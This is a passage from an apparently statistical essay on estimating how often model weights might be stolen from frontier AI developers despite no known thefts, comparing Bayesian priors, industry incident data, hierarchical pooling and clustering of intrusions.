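Kerman chose 1/3 because it gives a posterior probability of about 50% that the true rate is above the observed one. This holds only when there is at least one event. When the observed rate is zero, as in the running example, the true rate can't be below it, so the main argument for the neutral prior doesn't apply.

Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2008) examined the case of zero events in *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors*. According to Kerman, they criticise priors with a shape parameter below 1, especially those with one close to zero, for influencing the posterior too much. They backed the uniform prior over the other noninformative candidates in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009). Tuyl defends it again, for counts in several categories, in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model* (2017).

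The running example shows why they might worry. After 24 developer-years with no known thefts, the posterior median under the neutral prior is 0.004 thefts per developer-year. That means even odds that the average gap between thefts at a developer is more than 250 years. The equivalent figure is about 105 years under the Jeffreys prior and 35 under the uniform prior. A record of four calendar years seems far too short to justify even odds on an average gap of more than 250 years.

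But the uniform prior also has strange implications. It makes a rate between 10 and 11 thefts a year as likely as one between zero and one. When applied to a probability rather than a rate, it puts half its weight above 50%, which Winkler and colleagues consider plainly unrealistic for rare events.

Breitung and Maes also favour the uniform prior. They were responding to a dispute over a Canadian gas pipeline, whose joints one speaker had declared absolutely safe because none had ever failed. They argue that the uniform prior gives the shortest intervals that, on average, contain the true probability at the stated rate. But their average gives equal weight to every probability from 0 to 1. If most pipelines and AI developers have low failure probabilities, that average mostly reflects cases unlike theirs. Kerman makes much the same objection for clinical trials.

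Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, prefers a fourth candidate, the "maximum entropy" prior Gamma(1, T). In the running example it gives a mean of 0.021 and a 95% bound of 0.062. Semkow picks it because it has the lowest bias and risk of the priors he compares. However, he calculates both by substituting the observed rate, zero, for the true one, so low estimates inevitably score better.

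A worse problem is that this prior depends on how long the analyst watches, so the same data can give different answers. Someone who analyses all 24 clean developer-years at once gets Gamma(1, 48), with a mean of 0.021, while someone who sets the prior after 12 and then updates on the other 12 gets Gamma(1, 36), with a mean of 0.028.

Semkow shows that one popular prior, proportional to 1/λ, works only once there has been at least one event. With no events, the posterior has infinite weight near zero and can't give probabilities.

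Of these defaults, the Jeffreys prior seems the most reasonable single choice for the running example, mainly because it falls between two priors with opposite faults. The case for it is weak, and its annual probability of 2.0% is not much better supported than 1.4% or 4.0%.

### Candid or conservative?

Winkler and colleagues argue instead that, because the defaults disagree, analysts should use what they know. For the new contrast agent, they start with a mean risk of 0.15%, the same as the old agent's, and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. They fit these two judgements with a beta distribution, which plays the same role for probabilities as the gamma does for rates. After 167 patients without a reaction, the estimated risk is 0.022% and the 95% upper bound is 0.11%. They also vary the strength of the prior from the equivalent of one earlier patient to 5,000, and the bound never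 exceeds 0.4%, compared with 1.8% under the rule of three.

Their second example is Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, who was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder she tested positive for affects about one baby in 250,000, and the test catches nearly all cases. The family needed to know how often the test gives a false alarm, but the programme had never recorded one.

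Using the rule of three, the false-alarm rate is at most 3 in 13,000. Plugging in this conservative figure gives the most reassuring of three estimates, a less than 2% chance that Casey has the disorder, because a high false-alarm rate makes a positive result easier to dismiss. With a prior that drew on medical experts, the estimated false-alarm rate was 1 in 14,000 and Casey's chance was 5.3%. A false-alarm rate of zero would have made it 100%.

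A high estimate of the theft rate can backfire in the same way. Suppose all six developers adopt a new security programme and then go two more years without a theft. If the old rate was 0.125, the chance of seeing no thefts without the programme was only 22%, so the programme seems to be working. If the old rate was 0.021, that chance was 78%, and the lack of thefts is very weak evidence that the programme works. An analyst who chose the higher rate out of caution would trust the new defences too readily.

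These examples make a strong case against using an upper bound in further calculations. The case for informative priors is weaker, because a couple of reasonable judgements may not determine the answer. Kerman tried a similar method on a trial with two adverse events among 1,400 patients and found two quite different beta distributions with the same mean and the same 95% point. In the contrast-agent example, a second prior, roughly Beta(0.224, 149), also fits both judgements, and updating it on the 167 patients gives a risk of 0.071%, more than three times the published estimate.

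The published prior is also odd because its shape parameter, 0.042, puts more than half its probability on a risk below one in 500 million. Radiologists are unlikely to have believed this about a new agent when the old one harmed 15 patients in 10,000. The two judgements used to fit the prior were sensible, but fitting a curve to them added an assumption about very small risks that nobody had made.

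#### Browne's objection

Browne and Eddings each responded to the article in *Letters to the Editor* (2002). Browne objected that some investigators are unwilling to use a prior but still need an upper limit. For them he offered 3/(n + 1.7) as a better shortcut than 3/n. It is accurate to about 1% for three or more trials, while 3/n is 7.8% too high with 20 trials. With 24 trials, Browne's shortcut gives 11.7%, the same as the exact method, and 3/n gives 12.5%.

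Winkler replied that prior information matters most in the small samples Browne wanted to help with. He also objected to simple formulas that people apply without thinking, and noted that Browne had printed the exact formula with 0.95 instead of 0.05. With 24 trials, that error would change the bound from 11.7% to 0.2%.

Eddings suggested reporting the likelihood and leaving the prior to the reader. One version keeps every rate whose likelihood is at least 1/8 of the maximum, which in the running example means rates up to 0.087. Lowering the cutoff to 1/32 raises that limit to 0.144. Winkler agreed that researchers should publish the likelihood, but said that many readers can't turn it into a probability themselves and that decisions usually have to be made.

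Browne still has a point, because a bound without a prior shows which rates the record counts against, and people who otherwise disagree can accept it. But a planner can't use it to work out how likely a theft is next year.

### Choosing only the mean

Engineers who assess nuclear plants often have a rough idea of a failure rate but little else. Atwood (1994), in *Constrained Noninformative Priors*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, offers a compromise for them. The analyst chooses a mean, m, and the method supplies a distribution that is otherwise as uninformative as possible. For Poisson data it is

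Gamma(1/2, 1/(2m))

which is equivalent to half a failure in 1/(2m) years. Atwood's motive was that ordinary noninformative priors can be ridiculous for reliable equipment. The standard one for a probability has a mean of 1/2, as if a backup safety system would fail to start half the time.

Suppose a planner thinks 0.05 thefts per developer-year is a reasonable mean. This number is illustrative, and choosing a real one requires judging how far other firms' records apply to AI developers. The prior is then Gamma(1/2, 10), the posterior is Gamma(1/2, 34), and the annual probability of theft is 1.4%.

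Raising the prior's mean 25-fold, from 0.02 to 0.5, only raises the result from 1.0% to 1.9%. Because the shape is still 1/2, a clean record of 24 developer-years can't give more than the Jeffreys prior's 2.0%, however high the mean. This prior is unsuitable for someone who expects frequent thefts, because the result would reflect little of that expectation.

With Atwood's prior, the estimate can also be slow to rise when failures occur. In *Minimally Informative Prior Distributions for PSA*, Kelly, Youngblood and Vedros (2010) consider a pump with an assumed failure probability of 0.001. If the pump failed to start in 25 of 50 attempts, Atwood's prior would put the failure probability at only about 0.05, a tenth of what the Jeffreys prior gives. Similarly, if an analyst chose a prior mean of 0.002 thefts per developer-year and three thefts then occurred in 24 developer-years, the estimate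 would be 0.013, although the observed rate is 0.125.

The cause is a light tail, meaning that the prior gives almost no probability to rates far above its mean. Kelly and colleagues test priors with heavier tails. With these, the estimate stays close to the prior when the data agree with it and follows the data when they don't. Such priors need numerical software, which is no longer much of an obstacle. Kelly and colleagues also consider a mixture of two distributions, one for a component in good condition and one for a degraded component. A mixture could suit AI developers, since a planner may think their defences either mostly hold or have a serious unnoticed weakness.

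### Testing a prior by what it predicts

Few people have useful intuitions about shape parameters, but a planner can say whether five thefts in four years would have been a shock. Kerman recommends checking a prior on hypothetical outcomes before analysing the data, to see whether any of the resulting posteriors look unreasonable. A related check is to calculate what data the prior predicts. Under a gamma prior, the chance of no events in T developer-years is

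(b/(b+T))^a

For Gamma(1/2, 10), the chance of no thefts over 24 developer-years is 54%, and the chance of five or more is 7%. A planner who finds 7% far too high should lower the mean or change the shape.

The default priors fail this test because, with b = 0, the formula gives a clean record a probability of zero. This shows that nobody holds such a prior as an actual opinion about AI developers, though the resulting posteriors can still be useful.

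Quigley and Revie point out that experts should give their prior without knowing the data that will update it, but almost everyone who could advise on this subject already knows that there are no confirmed thefts of weights. If an adviser suggests a mean of 0.05 partly for that reason, updating on the 24 developer-years with no known theft counts the same evidence twice and makes the estimate too low. Building the prior from other evidence, such as the success rate of security tests, is safer.

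Near misses can also help estimate the rate. Gelman (2005) discusses the chance of a tied US presidential election, given no ties in 50 elections. The simple Bayesian answer is 1/52, but he would rather model how often a state comes within 10,000 votes of a tie, since close results are much more common than exact ties. The equivalent for AI developers is to estimate how often outsiders break in, and then what share of those break-ins end with stolen weights.

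Hostile outsiders are known to have broken in twice in the 24 developer-years, and neither break-in led to a known theft of weights. With Jeffreys priors for both quantities, the rate of break-ins is 2.5/24, or 0.104 per developer-year, and the share that leads to theft is 0.5/3, or 17%. Multiplying them gives 0.017 thefts per developer-year, compared with 0.021 when the rate is estimated directly from the absence of known thefts. With uniform priors, the results are 0.031 and 0.042. Two break-ins are too few to improve the estimate much, because the share that leads to theft still comes almost entirely from its prior. Multiplying the two quantities would become worthwhile with a few dozen well-documented break-ins.

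### Reporting several priors side by side

Winkler's reply to Eddings recommends that researchers commit to a prior and show how the results change under reasonable alternatives. The next table shows how the results for 24 developer-years change under three illustrative priors. The optimist and the middle planner use Atwood's method, with means of 0.01 and 0.05 respectively. The pessimist's prior is equivalent to having observed two thefts in ten developer-years.

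| Prior | Prior mean rate | Chance it gave to a clean record | Annual probability with no thefts | Annual probability if there had been one theft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimist, Gamma(1/2, 50) | 0.01 | 82% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Middle, Gamma(1/2, 10) | 0.05 | 54% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Pessimist, Gamma(2, 10) | 0.2 | 9% | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| Jeffreys | None | None | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| Uniform | None | None | 4.0% | 7.8% |

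The pessimist's estimate is higher than the one from the uniform prior, so an analyst can't treat the uniform result as an upper bound. Readers can also use the third column to weight the rows. Someone who considered the optimist and the pessimist equally credible beforehand should now favour the optimist by more than nine to one, because the clean record was that much more likely under the optimist's prior. Averaging their annual probabilities with those weights gives 1.1%.

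As the last column shows, one theft would roughly triple the optimist's estimate but raise the pessimist's by only about half. Publishing this column in advance makes it harder for anyone to quietly adjust their prior after a theft.

A table like this should come with a second one for other exposures. With the Jeffreys prior, the annual probability is 3.9% for 12 developer-years with no known thefts and 1.0% for 50. Varying both the default prior and the exposure gives estimates from 0.7% (neutral prior, 50 developer-years) to 7.7% (uniform prior, 12 developer-years), all consistent with no known thefts.

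## How far can rates from other industries be borrowed?

With no known thefts, the estimate for AI developers depends largely on the prior, and so far the priors have come from general rules or a planner's opinion. Atwood and Vaurio note that a prior based on the failure records of similar equipment often gives more accurate results than a noninformative one. Banks, hospitals and factories have reported many thousands of security incidents, but it is unclear whether those firms are similar enough to a frontier AI developer.

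### Full pooling, no pooling and partial pooling

Suppose other industries recorded 1,000 incidents in 10,000 firm-years, or 0.1 per firm-year, while AI developers recorded none in 24 developer-years. Full pooling assumes that AI developers have the same rate as other firms and combines the records, which lowers the estimate from 0.1 to 0.0998. No pooling uses only the AI developers' record, so the estimate stays at zero.

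Partial pooling falls between these extremes. It uses a hierarchical model, which has three levels:

1. Each firm has its own rate, λ, and its count over T years follows a Poisson distribution with mean λT.
2. The rates of firms in one sector come from a shared distribution, such as a gamma, centred on the sector's mean.
3. The sector means come from a wider distribution that covers all sectors.

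Records from many firms show how much rates vary within sectors and between them. The model uses this variation to move each firm's estimate towards its sector's mean, and each sector's towards the overall mean. Estimates move most when a firm has little data or when firms vary little. For example, if a sector's rates follow a Gamma(1, 10) distribution, with a mean of 0.1 incidents a year, a firm with three incidents in five years has an observed rate of 0.6 but an estimated rate of 0.27. A firm with no incidents in five years has an estimated rate of 0.067 instead of zero.

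Insurers set premiums in much the same way, and call the weight they give a customer's own record "credibility". *Counting models with excessive zeros ensuring stochastic monotonicity* (2026) credits a 1997 paper by Nelder and Verrall with connecting credibility theory to random effects, which are the deviations of individual firms or groups from the average.

In the running example, the six developers share one rate, so they count as a single sector. The prior for their rate is therefore the distribution of sector means. The table compares several such distributions, all with a mean of 0.1, and gives annual probabilities for one developer.

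| Assumption | Range covering the middle 90% of sectors | Weight on the outside mean | Estimated rate | Annual probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pooling | None | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Loose, Gamma(0.5, 5) | 0.0004 to 0.38 | 17% | 0.017 | 1.7% |
| Medium, Gamma(1, 10) | 0.005 to 0.30 | 29% | 0.029 | 2.9% |
| Tight, Gamma(5, 50) | 0.04 to 0.18 | 68% | 0.068 | 6.5% |
| Full pooling | All 0.1 | 100% | 0.1 | 9.5% |

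The loose and tight estimates use the same outside mean and the same clean record, so the fourfold difference between them comes entirely from how much they assume rates vary between sectors. The record of 24 clean developer-years is good evidence that AI development is one of the safer sectors if sectors differ a lot, but it was probably luck if they are much alike.

The estimate also depends on whether the six developers share one rate or each have their own. If each developer had its own rate, drawn independently from Gamma(0.5, 5), only that developer's four clean years would count towards its estimate. The estimate would then be 0.5/9, or 0.056, three times as high as with a shared rate.

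### How much do sectors vary?

The clean record had a 42% chance under the loose prior and a 14% chance under the tight one, so an analyst who began with equal confidence in both would now favour the loose prior by three to one and estimate an annual probability of 2.9%. But this evidence comes from a single group, and estimating the variation properly requires records from several. An analyst who kept only the closest comparisons might have just three: defence contractors, semiconductor companies and large technology companies.

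*Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) shows that when there are few groups, the choice of prior can badly distort estimates of how much the groups differ. Its example uses the effects of coaching for a US university entrance test at eight schools. With a uniform prior on the standard deviation between schools, the data supported values up to about 20 points. The inverse-gamma prior, which is supposedly noninformative, kept the estimate much closer to zero and so pulled the schools' results together.

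When Gelman kept only the first three schools, the uniform prior also failed, because it left a long tail of implausibly large values. He got sensible results from a half-Cauchy prior, which is highest at zero and falls off slowly. With one or two groups, the uniform prior leads to an infinite spread and therefore no pooling. He recommends the uniform prior as a starting point only when there are about five groups or more.

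Methods without a prior run into the opposite problem. Chung, Gelman and colleagues (2015) note in *Weakly Informative Prior for Point Estimation of Covariance Matrices in Hierarchical Models* that maximum likelihood estimates of variation are often degenerate when there are few groups. One such estimate is zero, which amounts to full pooling. In the running example, that would give an annual probability of 9.5% because there are too few groups, not because there is evidence that they are alike.

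*On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter* (2011) calls the half-Cauchy a sensible default for models with normally distributed data. It suits rates less well, because analysts usually model the logarithm of a rate. A half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 1 gives a 5% chance that the standard deviation of log rates across sectors exceeds 12.7. At 12.7, the highest and lowest rates among the middle 95% of sectors would each differ from the median by a factor of tens of billions.

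A half-normal prior seems more reasonable because its tail is much lighter. *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, favours one with a scale of 1. With rates on the log scale, the prior's median implies that 95% of sectors lie within a factor of about four of the median sector, and its 95th percentile implies a factor of 47. That range includes both the loose and the tight assumptions, so the prior reflects the uncertainty but does not resolve it.

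### Are AI developers exchangeable with other firms?

Hierarchical models treat groups as exchangeable, which means that before seeing the records, the analyst has no reason to expect any particular group's rate to be higher or lower than the others. The rates may still be very different. An analyst can't treat a group as exchangeable with supermarkets if they know that spies especially want what that group has.

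The three closest comparisons each fail in some respect. The entries in this table are judgements, not measurements.

| Group | Attacker interest | Size | Security spending | Disclosure duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defence contractors | Very similar, since states want their designs | From small workshops to giants | Government contracts set minimum standards | Reports go to government and mostly stay confidential |
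| Semiconductor companies | Similar, since states and rivals want designs and production methods | Large among the leaders | Probably high among the leaders | Listed companies must disclose material incidents |
| Large technology companies | Mixed, with many attackers after customer data or money | Similar, and three of them own AI developers | High | As for semiconductors, plus laws on breaches of personal data |

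Defence contractors face attackers most like those that target AI developers, but their public record of intrusions is the least useful. Large technology companies resemble AI developers in size and budget, but many of their incidents involve customer accounts and are irrelevant to the theft of model weights.

Differences in disclosure rules alone can make one sector appear to be broken into more often than another. ISS-Corporate's *Discerning Cyber Risk* (2026) found that finance and health care accounted for 58% of reported incidents at companies in the Russell 3000, an index of US shares, from 2022 to 2024. Both sectors have strict disclosure rules. A stolen chip design contains no personal data, so the theft would not trigger the laws that require a hospital to tell patients about a breach.

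A firm's size affects both its exposure to attack and its preparedness. The Office of Financial Research's *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* uses scores from CyberCube, a security ratings company, and finds that exposure rises with revenue in every sector. Preparedness is lowest among firms with revenues of $1 million to $10 million and rises sharply for the largest firms. The scores come from CyberCube's model rather than from observed attacks, so they can't show whether larger firms are broken into more often.

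Defence contractors are probably the best comparison for the theft of weights, but nobody outside government can see enough of their record of intrusions to use it. The public data come from firms much less like AI developers, which is a good reason to prefer a wide prior to a narrow one.

### What the largest public dataset shows

The *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), by the research firm Cyentia Institute, applies this kind of model to data from a commercial database of over 150,000 security incidents, compiled from breach notices, company filings, lawsuits and freedom of information requests. It counts each organisation's incidents in overlapping 12-month windows from 2008 to 2024, then uses random effects to estimate how the incident rate varies by industry, revenue and year.

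The chance that a typical firm has at least one incident in the next year rose from 2.5% in 2008 to 9.3% in 2024. The third column of the table converts each probability to a rate, assuming that all firms in the row have the same rate.

| Firms | Annual probability | Equivalent Poisson rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical firm | 9.3% | 0.098 |
| Manufacturing | 11.2% | 0.119 |
| Public sector | 10.9% | 0.115 |
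| Health care | 9.1% | 0.095 |
| Information | 8.4% | 0.088 |
| Retail | 7.3% | 0.076 |
| Finance | 6.8% | 0.070 |
| Utilities | 4.5% | 0.046 |
| Entertainment | 4.1% | 0.042 |

The outside mean of 0.1 in the running example is close to Cyentia's figure for a typical firm. A firm's size matters more than its industry. Firms with revenues above $100 billion have 3.46 times the overall median probability, and firms with revenues below $10 million have 0.60 times the median.

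The sector ranking is less reliable than its precise figures make it look. An appendix to the same study puts the information sector at 1.55 times the median sector and manufacturing at only 1.03 times, although manufacturing has the higher probability in the main results. The study is also inconsistent about how far the risk to the very largest firms has fallen since 2008, giving 50% in its key findings and a third in the main text.

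#### The denominator

Cyentia doesn't know how many firms exist worldwide, so it calculates the 9.3% probability by dividing by the number of organisations already in its incident database. This leaves out firms with no known incident, so the result is higher than the share of all firms that have an incident each year. Cyentia argues that firms prone to future incidents have probably had one before, and that a high estimate is more suitable for risk management.

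The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2022) covered 77,000 incidents at 35,000 organisations over ten years. Every one of those organisations had at least one incident in the decade, so their average rate was bound to be at least 0.1 a year, even if incidents were very rare among firms in general.

That edition also reported lower figures based on all registered US organisations. Using this denominator lowered the annual probability from 11.53% to 0.46% for firms with revenues of $10 million to $100 million, and from 17.04% to 6.56% for firms with revenues of $1 billion to $10 billion. Above $100 billion, the two figures were almost identical, at 29.33% and 29.30%, presumably because nearly every firm that large has had a known incident.

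The choice of denominator therefore matters little for Google or Microsoft but a great deal for the general outside mean. The distributions that Cyentia fitted in 2022 imply a mean of 0.149 incidents per firm-year with the narrow denominator and 0.008 with the wide one. Under the loose assumption, with a shape of 0.5, an AI developer's annual probability is 1.8% with the first mean and 0.6% with the second. Under the tight assumption, with a shape of 5, the probabilities are 8.2% and 0.8%, a wider gap because an analyst who borrows heavily from the outside mean also takes on nearly all of its uncertainty.

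Another weakness is that the windows overlap. In the 2022 edition, ten years of data provided up to 107 windows per firm, and a single incident could appear in twelve of them. The overlap adds no information about the rate, so an analyst who treated the windows as independent would be far too confident in the estimate.

#### Using the sectors to estimate the variation

The study's appendix gives relative probabilities for 20 sectors, from 0.62 times the median for utilities to 1.60 times for education. Their standard deviation is 26% of their mean. A gamma distribution with that relative spread has a shape parameter of about 15. Using it would make AI developers' estimated rate 0.086 a year and their annual probability 8.2%, close to the result of full pooling.

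That would be a poor use of the data, because the model has already pulled the sectors' rates closer together and the narrow denominator leaves out the safest firms. The 2022 edition found that rates vary much more among firms within an industry than between industries. In its model with the narrow denominator, the middle 95% of firms range from about 0.02 to 0.56 incidents a year. A gamma distribution with that relative spread has a shape of about 0.9 and gives AI developers a rate of 0.027. That figure is easier to defend, because six unusual companies seem more like a draw from the population of firms than like a typical new sector.

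#### Which incidents are counted?

The incidents in Cyentia's database include ransomware, accidental disclosures, fraud, defaced websites and system failures. Few resemble a state quietly copying a company's most valuable files. Cyentia suggests that public counts levelled off in the mid-2010s partly because intruders had become more discreet. The database is probably least complete for the attackers who would want model weights.

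The outside data look about right for the broadest definition of a compromise. In the 2022 edition, the chances of at least one, two and three incidents a year at firms above $100 billion add up to 0.42, so the expected number is at least that high. The known cases at AI developers give 0.33 per developer-year when every kind of unauthorised access counts. The agreement is partly luck, because the definitions differ, but it shows that AI developers' known record is not very different from that of other big companies.

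For theft of weights, the outside rate needs to be multiplied by the share of incidents equivalent to such a theft. If that share were 1%, the outside mean would fall from 0.1 to 0.001, and even the loose prior would give a rate below 0.001. Nobody has measured this share, and it could easily affect the estimate more than the choice between a loose and a tight prior.

### Adjusting for known differences

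Instead of rejecting a comparison because firms differ, an analyst can include the differences in the model. These measured characteristics are called covariates, and they enter through a regression on the logarithm of the rate:

log λ = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + u

Here α sets the baseline, each x is a characteristic such as size, each β is the effect of that characteristic, and u is the group's remaining difference that the characteristics don't explain. The logarithm keeps the predicted rate positive and makes the effects multiply. A β of 0.69 doubles the rate for each extra unit of x, because exp(0.69) is about 2. Groups that were not exchangeable at first may become so after this adjustment, if the characteristics capture the important differences between them.

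In *Statistical Models for the Number of Successful Cyber Intrusions* (2019), Leslie, Harang and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory tried to predict the number of intrusions at an organisation from its characteristics. Their data came from a company that monitors other organisations' networks, and gave the number of intrusions at each of 41 clients over several months. They counted only malware that analysts had detected and confirmed. The predictors were visits to eight kinds of web domain, violations of security policy, the number of computers, the number of Google Scholar results for the organisation's name, and how closely the organisation resembled a university or research institution.

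Ordinary linear regression failed, predicting −62.7 intrusions for an organisation that had 149. The team then fitted Poisson and negative binomial regressions, both of which model the logarithm of the expected count. They preferred the negative binomial, which allows counts to vary more than a Poisson model does. The version that best removed the excess variation was a poor fit for the two organisations with the most intrusions, so they chose one that was almost a Poisson model.

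In that model, each extra policy violation was associated with 24% more intrusions. Research-oriented organisations had 6.5 times as many intrusions as otherwise identical ordinary organisations, and educational institutions had 14 times as many. Google Scholar results did not help predict intrusions, and the number of computers mattered less than security experts had expected.

The estimate of a higher rate at research organisations, which seems relevant to AI developers, is fragile. The model estimated 14 coefficients from 41 clients, of which only seven were research-oriented and two were educational. The approximate 95% interval for educational institutions runs from 1.5 to 127 times the ordinary rate. The team also formed its hypothesis about research organisations after a preliminary look at the intrusion counts, then tested it on the same clients, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

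The result for policy violations has a different problem, because the same monitoring company recorded both the violations and the intrusions. It would tend to record more of each for clients it watched more closely. The study is good evidence that organisations' rates differ enormously and that expert guesses about the reasons can be wrong, but its coefficients are not reliable enough to apply to a frontier developer.

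Later work has used more data. RiskRecon (2023), a company that rates firms' security, found that breaches were nine times as frequent among its worst-rated firms as among its best-rated. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment Using Insurtech-Empowered Risk Factors* (Guo, Zhang and Quan, 2025) combined several public incident datasets with 527 characteristics of individual organisations, including customer reviews. Its models predicted with reasonable accuracy which kinds of incident an organisation would have, but the number of incidents remained difficult to predict.

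Multiplying such effects from separate studies can count the same benefit twice. Starting from 0.1, an analyst might multiply by 2.49, Cyentia's figure for firms with revenues of $10 billion to $100 billion, and then divide by three for good security, to get 0.083. But large firms tend to have better security, so the 2.49 already includes some of that benefit.

The most important covariate is whether a company holds frontier model weights. No bank or retailer does, so we can't use their records to estimate how much holding weights raises the intrusion rate. That effect is included in u, the part particular to the group, and the only evidence about it is the AI developers' own short record.

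### When a clean record is less reassuring

Gamma updating lowers the estimated rate with each year that passes without an event. But the model in *Modelling and predicting enterprise-level cyber risk* (Zängerle and Schiereck, 2025), fitted to a database of operational losses, predicts that a company's exposure rises when it has reported no cyber loss in previous years and falls when it has.

This could happen if companies tighten their security after an incident and relax it during quiet periods. The result does not contradict gamma updating, which assumes a constant rate, but if the rate rises during quiet years, the drop from 0.1 to 0.017 in the running example is too large. The losses in the database are probably a poor guide to espionage, so the result justifies caution but not a correction to the estimate.

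Zero-inflated models, which add a group whose count is always zero, can lead to the opposite mistake. Leslie and colleagues suspected that their data mixed two populations, organisations with no intrusions and organisations with some, and planned to try such a model. Suppose an analyst gives a 10% chance that AI developers belong to the always-zero group and a 90% chance that they each have 0.1 intrusions a year on average. After 24 developer-years without an intrusion, the chance that they are immune rises to 55%. Nobody seriously believes that AI developers are immune to theft, so the analyst should leave this group out.

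Better data on other industries may not arrive soon. Lopez, Denuit and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Risk*, built a hierarchical model of insurance claims for the Casualty Actuarial Society. Public data were too scarce to illustrate the model, so they generated an artificial database, setting its parameters partly by expert judgement. Such a database is useful for testing a method, but it can't supply an independent rate for other industries.

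### Borrowing a rate of break-ins

*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) suggests a more promising way to borrow rates, though only as future work. The method would split the path to a serious incident into stages, start with an industry prior for each stage's conversion rate, and update it with an organisation's own data.

For AI developers, the stages could be the two in the earlier near-miss calculation, a break-in and then a theft. Other industries have had many break-ins but almost no thefts of weights. AI developers have had two known break-ins in 24 developer-years, a rate of 0.083, which is close to the outside mean of 0.1. The loose prior gives 2.5/29, or 0.086, and the tight one gives 7/74, or 0.095, so the two estimates now differ by about 10% instead of fourfold.

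An outside mean of 0.1 may be too high, since system intrusions made up just under half of the incidents in Cyentia's 2022 data. Halving the mean to 0.05 gives estimates of 0.074 with the loose prior and 0.056 with the tight one. Multiplying the four estimates, two for each mean, by the 17% share from the near-miss calculation gives 0.009 to 0.016 thefts per developer-year. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the 17% share, and more data on ordinary break-ins at other companies would not improve that figure.

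## Do intrusions strike firms independently?

Intrusions often come in groups, because one attacker or one faulty piece of software can reach many firms. The estimates so far have mostly assumed that thefts at different developers are independent. A clean record at six developers is therefore weaker evidence of safety than those estimates suggest.

Suppose each of six developers has a 5% chance of being broken into next year. If the intrusions are independent, the chance that none of the six is broken into is 0.95^6, or 73.5%, so the chance that at least one is broken into is 26.5%. If intrusions always hit all six or none, that chance is only 5%. The expected number of victims is 0.3 in both cases, but the chance that all six are broken into is one in 64 million in the first case and one in 20 in the second.

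The real risk probably lies between these extremes. If a shared event had a 2.5% chance of striking all six, and separate intrusions made up the rest of each developer's 5%, the chance of at least one victim would be 16.6%. A forecast of 26.5% that at least one of six similar developers will be broken into could therefore mean a 5% chance for each if intrusions are independent, 26.5% if they always strike all six together, or anything in between.

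### Why counts vary more than a Poisson model allows

In a Poisson model, the variance of a count equals its mean, and overdispersion is any variance beyond that. Cyentia's 2022 figures show an example among firms with revenues above $100 billion. These firms had a 29.3% chance of at least one incident in a year, which in a Poisson model would mean an average of 0.35 incidents per firm. The true average was at least 0.42, so some firms had repeated incidents more often than the model predicts.

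In *Could we have multiple security incidents in a single year?* (2025), the Cyentia Institute says it left multi-incident figures out of its latest study partly because users said most risk tools model only the chance of a single event.

Overdispersion arises partly because firms differ in size, defences and appeal to attackers, and partly because attackers run campaigns against many targets and firms share suppliers and software. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, about 18,000 customers installed a software update in which Russian hackers had hidden a back door. The White House said in February 2021 that the hackers had gone on to compromise about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. The campaign had either about 18,000 victims or about 109, depending on whether an unused back door counts as an intrusion.

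A campaign in May 2026 reached two AI developers. Attackers planted malicious code in TanStack, a free software library, and the code then spread on its own to other packages. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* counts over 170 affected packages, but many had the same publisher. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) names five publishers, including the French developer Mistral. Mistral (2026) traced its part in the incident to one developer's device and found no effect on its wider infrastructure.

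OpenAI was a sixth victim. Two employees' devices downloaded the code, and the attackers stole credentials and reached a limited number of internal code repositories, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages*. OpenAI said in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that it found no evidence that the attackers had compromised its intellectual property.

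The earlier table of known cases leaves this one out. Adding it raises the number of break-ins by hostile outsiders at the six developers from two to three, and the rate from 0.08 to 0.13 per developer-year. The near-miss estimate of thefts rises only from 0.017 to 0.018, because a third break-in without a known theft also lowers the estimated share of break-ins that lead to theft.

Shared suppliers seem to be a growing problem. Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026) reports Verizon's finding that third parties played a part in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier. This suggests that analysts who treat intrusions at different firms as independent are leaving out a common route of attack. The share doesn't measure how dependent those intrusions are, though, because a supplier's mistake can expose just one customer.

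### Lasting differences and clustering in time

Lasting differences between firms don't have the same effect as clustering in time. If one developer always has a rate of 0.2 and the other five each have 0.02, the next intrusion will probably be at the first developer. If all six share a rate that is low in most years and high in a few, several intrusions will probably come in the same high-rate year.

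Lasting differences between developers' rates do not alone undermine the rule of three. The sum of independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, even if their rates differ, so a record of no thefts in 24 developer-years still limits the average rate of these six developers to 0.125 a year. The limit for any single developer is much higher, since its own four years without a theft give a bound of 3/4, or 0.75 a year, and only an assumption that the developers are alike can lower that bound.

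Clustering in time is a bigger problem because it makes the total number of intrusions overdispersed. With a long enough record, an analyst could check whether the same firms suffer intrusions year after year or different firms suffer them in the same weeks, but the analyst can't do this if there have been no thefts.

### The negative binomial model

The usual model for overdispersed counts is the negative binomial. It starts with a Poisson count whose mean is μ, then multiplies that mean by a random factor from a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 1/k. The resulting count has

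variance = μ + μ²/k

chance of no events = (1 + μ/k)^(−k)

A small k means a lot of extra variation, and as k grows the model approaches the Poisson model. At a rate of 0.1 thefts per developer-year, the expected number in 24 developer-years is 2.4. The Poisson model gives a variance of 2.4 and a 9% chance of no thefts. With k = 1, the variance is 8.2 and the chance of no thefts is 29%.

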